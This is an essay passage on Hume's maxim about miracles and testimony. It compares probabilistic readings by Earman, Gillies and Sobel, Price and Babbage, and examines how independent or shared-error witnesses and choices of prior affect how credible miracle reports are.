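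Price accordingly tried to show that the apostles were not under suspicion. He says they describe the miracles of Jesus with the same artless simplicity as Peter's denial and the crucifixion, so we have almost as much reason to believe in the miracles as in those events. This simplicity is some evidence against invention. But people who were sincere but mistaken would also write simply, and the example of the heap of balls shows that an honest witness with ordinary senses may still be wrong in most of his reports of something rare. Price nearly admits this in a footnote, where he says that we would at first doubt our own eyes if we saw something very strange. He adds that we could overcome the doubt if we saw it repeatedly and others saw it too, and that agreement among independent witnesses can also overcome doubt about a report. This argument is better than the one about the heap because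 it relies on more evidence instead of denying that more is needed.

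## When can testimony make a miracle credible?

Hume's maxim is that testimony establishes a miracle only if the falsehood of the testimony would be more miraculous than the event it reports. Most readers take "more miraculous" to mean "less probable", but they disagree about which two probabilities Hume wanted us to compare. Whether his maxim is true, false or trivial depends on which two he meant.

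### Four readings of the maxim

Let M be the claim that a certain miracle happened, and T the fact that a witness reports it. All the probabilities below are conditional on our other knowledge.

Earman points out that Hume describes someone who has already heard the report. Both probabilities should therefore take it into account, and the maxim requires

P(M | T) > P(not-M | T).

These two probabilities add up to 1, so the testimony must make the miracle more probable than not.

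Gillies (1991), in *A Bayesian proof of a humean principle*, and Sobel, in an article of the same year, instead compared the miracle's prior with the probability of getting a false report of it:

P(M) > P(T and not-M).

Any testimony that meets Earman's condition also meets this one:

1. P(M | T) is P(M and T) ÷ P(T), and P(not-M | T) is P(not-M and T) ÷ P(T). If P(M | T) is the larger, then P(M and T) > P(not-M and T).
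2. P(M) is at least as large as P(M and T), since M is true whenever M and T both are.
3. Therefore P(M) > P(T and not-M).

The converse fails, because people may not report a real miracle. Suppose ten miracles happen on ten million comparable occasions, and witnesses report only one of them. On five other occasions, they report a miracle that did not happen. Ten is more than five, so these reports meet Gillies and Sobel's condition, but only one report in six is true. Earman derives the exact requirement, which is P(M) > P(T and not-M) ÷ P(T | M). If the witness is certain to report a real miracle, P(T | M) is 1 and the two conditions are the same. Religious enthusiasts would be very unlikely to keep quiet about a miracle they had seen, so the difference is small in the cases that interested Hume most.

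Two older readings come from Price and from Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical computers. The table shows whether each condition is necessary, and whether it is sufficient, for testimony to make an improbable event more probable than not.

| Reading | Condition | Necessary? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, as Earman reconstructs it | P(M) > P(not-M given T) | No | Yes |
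| Babbage, in one version | P(M) > P(T given not-M) | Very nearly | No |
| Gillies and Sobel | P(M) > P(T and not-M) | Yes | No |
| Earman | P(M given T) > P(not-M given T) | Yes | Yes |

Price attributed his version to Hume in order to refute it, and the lottery example does refute it. Gillies and Sobel's condition gives the right result for the lottery. With 1,000 tickets and a clerk who is wrong one time in ten, the probability that a particular ticket wins is 1/1,000, while the probability that the clerk names it falsely is only about 1/10,000.

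Earman's reading makes Hume's maxim true but uninformative. In 1993 he counted this in favour of the reading, since Hume had called the principle a "general maxim". In his 2000 book, he complained that the maxim was an unhelpful tautology and quoted George Campbell's remark that it was a most certain truth but "the least significant" ever announced so solemnly.

Hume's essay does not settle which reading is right. Hume says that if the falsehood of the testimony would be more miraculous than the event, "then, and not till then" can the witness command his belief. This suggests a condition that is sufficient as well as necessary, as Earman's is. But Hume also supposes in Part 1 that the falsehood of the testimony would be "a real prodigy", and still argues against the miracle. This makes no sense on Earman's reading, because if the testimony is almost certainly true after we have weighed everything,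 the miracle almost certainly happened. Earman concedes that Gillies and Sobel's version fits this passage better.

Millican (2013) objects that Earman refers very little to Hume's text and supports his reading mainly by showing that other probabilistic readings fail. This is a good objection, because Hume could have held a false principle, especially as he did not know the probability calculus. Earman's reading also fits poorly with Hume's description of his procedure, in which he weighs one miracle against the other and then pronounces his decision. If the two weights are P(M | T) and P(not-M | T), he has already decided how probable the miracle is, given the testimony, before he starts weighing.

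The second half of the maxim raises a similar problem. Hume says that even when the testimony outweighs the evidence against the miracle, there is "a mutual destruction of arguments", and we should believe only as strongly as the difference between the two allows. Earman calls this double counting, because P(M | T) already reflects the evidence on both sides. That is true on Earman's reading of the maxim. But if the first half compares the evidence on each side before combining it, as in Gillies and Sobel's version, Hume still needs a rule for how strongly to believe the better-supported side. Subtraction is a crude rule, but it does not count any evidence twice.

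### How rare must false reports be?

Gillies and Sobel's condition is a useful test because we can estimate each side of it separately. Suppose the prior is again Earman's one in 100 million, and a religious witness would almost certainly report the miracle if it happened. Over 100 million such occasions, we would expect about one true report. The probability that a given report is true then depends on how often similar witnesses would report this miracle when it had not happened.

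| Probability of a false report if there is no miracle | False reports in 100 million occasions | Probability that a report is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in a million | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The first column concerns false reports of this one miracle, not the witness's general error rate, so a figure of one in 100 million is less absurd than it sounds. But it is hard to see how anyone could establish that figure, because it has to include lies, delusions, tricks by other people and honest mistakes, and any one of these could easily be more common.

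We could try to estimate the rate from past cases, but we would have to decide which witnesses to count. Earman expects that religious enthusiasts in general have often believed in miracles that did not happen. But he imagines witnesses who think faith should not depend on miracles and are determined to keep false ones out of the record. Such people would probably make far fewer mistakes. Hume's survey of miracle stories does not help much, because he gives too little detail about each case to show whether the witnesses were deceived.

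### Adding independent witnesses

Finding more witnesses is a more promising way to overcome a small prior, and Price stressed how much their agreement can prove. If the witnesses are independent, we multiply their likelihood ratios. Suppose each is ten times as likely to report the miracle if it happened as if it did not. With a prior of one in 100 million, eight witnesses bring the odds to about even, and nine bring them to about ten to one in favour.

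Independence here means that if we already knew whether the miracle happened, learning what one witness said would not change how likely the others were to report it. Since we don't know, hearing one report still makes the miracle somewhat more probable, and so makes us expect more reports of it.

Early attempts to calculate the effect of agreement were less careful. An anonymous essay in the *Philosophical Transactions* for 1699, probably by the clergyman George Hooper, considered several people who each give an assurance a that something has happened. The first leaves 1 − a of the matter unassured, the second provides a fraction a of what is left, and so on. N reporters together then give a probability of

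1 − (1 − a)^N.

By this formula, 22 people who each give an assurance of only 0.1 would together give an assurance of about 0.9. Earman notes that the formula holds only in special circumstances. For example, if the event had a probability of 0.1 before anyone spoke, a witness whose testimony leaves it at 0.1 has given us no evidence, and neither have 22 such witnesses.

Babbage applied a better method to Hume in the second edition of his *Ninth Bridgewater Treatise* (1838). He accepted Hume's maxim and wrote that Hume's main argument "never has, and never will be refuted", but he argued that testimony could meet the maxim's condition. He took the prior probability of a return to life from the rule of succession, which gives 1/(m + 2) if m people have died and none has returned. He set m at a trillion, far more than the number of people who have ever lived, and assumed that each witness tells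 one falsehood for every ten truths.

For n witnesses who agree, the odds in favour of the resurrection are then 10^n to about 10^12. Twelve witnesses fall just short of even odds, and thirteen make the resurrection about ten times as probable as not. Babbage also considered a stricter interpretation of the maxim, which requires the probability that the witnesses are all wrong to be smaller than the miracle's prior probability. This takes 25 witnesses, or 13 if each tells only one falsehood for every hundred truths. He concluded that if independent witnesses are right more often than wrong, some finite number of them will always be enough.

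Earman shows that even weaker witnesses can be enough, provided each is somewhat more likely to report the miracle if it happened than if it did not. Suppose that each would report a real miracle with probability 0.9, but would also report one with probability 0.6 when nothing had happened. The likelihood ratio is only 1.5, yet 46 such independent witnesses would overcome a prior of one in 100 million. Earman suggests that people overlooked this because Laplace had assumed that a witness who reports a real event with probability p reports a false one with probability 1 − p. If the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, extra witnesses make no difference, and if it is below 1, they make the miracle less probable. If the witnesses vary in quality, their ratios must also not approach 1 too quickly as their number grows.

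Reports of different miracles are harder to combine than reports of the same miracle. Suppose that, after the testimony, each of 100 reported miracles has a probability of 1/100. If the miracles are independent, the probability that at least one happened is about 0.63. But they may all depend on there being a God who performs them, and someone who gives such a God a probability of 1/100 cannot give a higher probability to at least one of the miracles having happened. Earman finds that, under suitable conditions, two reports of different miracles support the claim that some miracle happened better than either report does alone. But while an endless series of independent reports of the same miracle would make that miracle certain in the limit, an endless series of reports of different miracles does not always make it certain that some miracle happened.

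### Witnesses who share a mistake

Babbage restricted his result to independent witnesses. He wrote that nobody had yet collected enough facts to treat collusion mathematically. Even without those facts, a simple calculation shows how much difference a shared source of error makes.

Suppose that if no miracle happened, there is one chance in 1,000 that something would lead all the witnesses to report it anyway, such as a fraud that fools them all. Otherwise they err independently, each with probability 1/10. Suppose also that they are certain to report a real miracle. The probability that n witnesses all report a miracle that did not happen is then

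1/1,000 + 999/1,000 × (1/10)^n.

| Witnesses who agree | Likelihood ratio if they are independent | Likelihood ratio with the shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 9 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10^100 | 1,000 |

The shared risk limits the ratio to at most 1,000, since the probability of the reports is at most 1 if the miracle happened and at least 1/1,000 if it did not. If the miracle has a prior probability of one in 100 million, the odds against it are still about 100,000 to 1, whether there are nine witnesses or a hundred. For the miracle to be more probable than not, the shared risk would have to be below about one in 100 million. This is Gillies and Sobel's condition again, with T standing for all the testimony combined.

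Witnesses can make the same mistake without speaking to one another. Ten strangers at different points on a lake shore might all see a man walking along a sandbar just below the surface and honestly report that he walked on water. If nobody knows about the sandbar, their reports look like ten independent pieces of evidence, although the sandbar led to all of them. Checking for a sandbar would be far more useful than finding an eleventh witness.

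The philosopher Arif Ahmed therefore argues in *Hume and the Independent Witnesses* (2015) that even witnesses who have not colluded lack the kind of independence that would undermine Hume's argument. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) concludes that Babbage's argument is correct for independent witnesses, but that probably no real case meets its formal requirements. The lake example makes this plausible. "No miracle happened" covers many situations, and people are much more likely to report a miracle in some of them than in others. When one witness's report raises the probability of a deceptive situation, it also raises the probability that the other witnesses will make the same mistake.

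The same error is common outside religion. Repeated measurements with one faulty instrument all share its fault, and a single flood can disable several safety systems in a nuclear reactor. Anyone who multiplies the separate probabilities of failure will greatly underestimate the chance that they all fail together.

Dependence also matters for the best-known modern calculation about the resurrection of Jesus, which the philosophers Timothy and Lydia McGrew published in 2009. They estimated a likelihood ratio of 1,000 for each of thirteen disciples, 100 for the women who reported the empty tomb, and 1,000 for the conversion of Paul. Multiplying these gives 10^44, enough to overcome almost any prior a critic might propose. But a factor of 10^39 comes from treating the thirteen disciples as independent. If there was even one chance in a million that a shared mistake or deception would have led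 all thirteen to testify as they did, their combined ratio is at most a million, and the total is at most 10^11. That would still be very strong evidence, but not enough to make the resurrection more likely than not for someone whose prior was one in a trillion.

Defenders of the resurrection answer that many of the apostles died for proclaiming it, and that people do not usually die for something they know to be untrue (described in Reppert 1998, *Hume on Miracles, Frequencies, and Prior Probabilities*). Hume could reply that a group of people dying for a known falsehood would be strange, but less strange than a dead man's return to life. The willingness to die is good evidence against deliberate fraud but much weaker evidence against a sincere mistake, because people do die for false beliefs that they hold sincerely. The argument therefore depends on how probable it was that the disciples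 would come to share such a mistake, which we cannot tell from the number of disciples.

### Frequencies or beliefs about God?

The priors used in the examples so far, one in 100 million and one in a trillion, were only illustrations. Hume wanted to base the prior on experience alone. He argued that attributing a miracle to an almighty being does not make it "a whit more probable", since we know what such a being does only from its works in the usual course of nature. On this view, we should compare how often people have testified falsely with how often nature has departed from its laws.

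Reppert objects that nobody can set a prior from past frequencies alone. The resurrection of Jesus belongs to the class of reported miracles, but also to the classes of events reported in Scripture, events reported by Peter, and events basic to a religion. These classes may contain very different proportions of true reports. Christians and their critics also disagree about whether Jesus performed any miracles, so they can't use the frequency of his miracles to settle their dispute.

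This is the same problem as Venn's Englishman with consumption in Madeira. Reppert adds that the most specific statistic may rest on very few cases. In his example, a baseball manager has to choose between two batters. One does better against left-handed pitchers in general, but the other has done better against today's left-handed pitcher, whom each has faced only ten or eleven times. The manager must judge whether so few attempts should count, and Reppert argues that the frequencies do not determine the answer.

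The example shows that the manager needs judgement as well as frequencies, but not that he can do without them. Whichever statistic he chooses is based on hits and attempts that everyone agrees took place. A believer who sets aside how often dead people return needs some other support for a higher prior probability.

Reppert bases the prior probability of a miracle on beliefs about God. If God exists, people can have reasonable expectations about what God would do, and healings and resurrections fit the Christian idea of God better than helping a college football team win championships. Suppose a believer gives a probability of 1/2 that such a God exists, and 1/1,000 that this God, if real, would raise a certain prophet from the dead. The prior for the resurrection is then about 1/2,000. A sceptic who puts the same two probabilities at 1/1,000 and 1/1,000,000 has a prior of about one in a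 billion. (Both priors leave out the minute probability that the prophet would revive without God.) If they agree that the testimony has a likelihood ratio of a million, the believer ends with odds of about 500 to 1 in favour, and the sceptic with odds of about 1,000 to 1 against.

Dorothy Coleman, whose account of Hume's probabilities Vanderburgh later developed, thinks this approach would justify too much. People could equally well attribute an odd event to aliens, demons or gremlins by making suitable assumptions about how such creatures behave. Reppert answers that a hypothesis about gremlins deserves attention only if its proponents say in advance what gremlins are likely to do, so that evidence can count against it. He says belief in the resurrection meets this standard, since the discovery of Jesus's body would have been devastating to it.

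This answers the charge that supernatural explanations can never be tested, but it leaves a problem about the prior. If the believer expects God to raise Jesus because the Gospels describe God in that way, using the Gospels again as evidence would count them twice. The believer needs grounds independent of these reports, such as a philosophical argument for a good God who would want to reveal himself. People disagree about such arguments at least as much as they do about miracles.

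The axioms of probability do not settle the disagreement. Earman accepts that the philosopher Richard Swinburne can consistently argue that the evidence strongly supports the existence of the Christian God. Earman also obeys the axioms when he assigns that God a low probability on the same evidence. Reppert concludes that believers and unbelievers should try to persuade each other and stop calling each other irrational. That goes too far if it means that every consistent prior is equally sensible, since Reppert himself thinks the evidence against gremlins is strong enough to make belief in them suspect. But he is right that Hume's appeal to experience does not require everyone to adopt the same prior.

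One way to avoid the dispute is to give miracles an infinitesimal prior, which is above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. Earman reports that Sobel considered this. But multiplying an infinitesimal prior by any ordinary likelihood ratio leaves it infinitesimal, so no finite amount of evidence could make a miracle credible, just as with a prior of zero.

### Is "abject failure" a fair verdict?

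Earman calls Hume's essay an "abject failure" and sums up much of his case as a dilemma. If Hume meant only that we should be very cautious about reports of miracles, his opponents already agreed. If he meant that no testimony could ever make a miracle credible, he was wrong. Babbage's result supports Earman's second point, because a prior above zero cannot by itself rule out that some possible group of witnesses could make a miracle credible. Hume did not provide the argument he had promised, which was to be "an everlasting check" on superstition.

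A third claim lies between these two, that no miracle on record has had strong enough testimony. Earman considers this claim important but complains that Hume supports it with a hasty survey. Hume's essay never examines the evidence for the resurrection of Jesus, which was the main subject of the debate in Britain. Vanderburgh replies that a maxim is only a rule of method, which we should follow unless we have adequate reason to trust a particular report. This makes Hume's position more reasonable, but it also means that we have to examine a report to know whether it is an exception. Hume told Blair that everyone he had known to examine nonsense of this kind ended up believing it, which may be a shrewd remark about psychology but gives us no reason to think that a report is false.

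Earman responds to reports of alien abduction much as Hume responds to reports of miracles. Many Americans say that aliens have abducted them, and Earman does not believe them. He doubts that such witnesses are even minimally reliable, and he denies that they are independent, since they have seen the same television programmes. He does not attribute his disbelief to a prior probability of zero, since other planets may well have life, or to a merely tiny prior, since he would remain unconvinced even if hundreds of millions of people reported abductions. He says that physical evidence, such as pieces of a flying saucer, could change his mind. He compares miracle reports to reports from faith-healing meetings, where he thinks collective hysteria makes accurate reporting impossible.

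He presents this as a personal opinion that only empirical research could confirm, whereas Hume presented his as a principle. The difference is real, but "abject" is too harsh. When Hume attributed the story of Queen Elizabeth's return to knavery and folly, he was comparing the miracle with the probability that all the witnesses were wrong together. Dependent witnesses require that comparison, and Babbage's calculation omits it. Hume's mistake was to think he knew the result in advance for every religious miracle.
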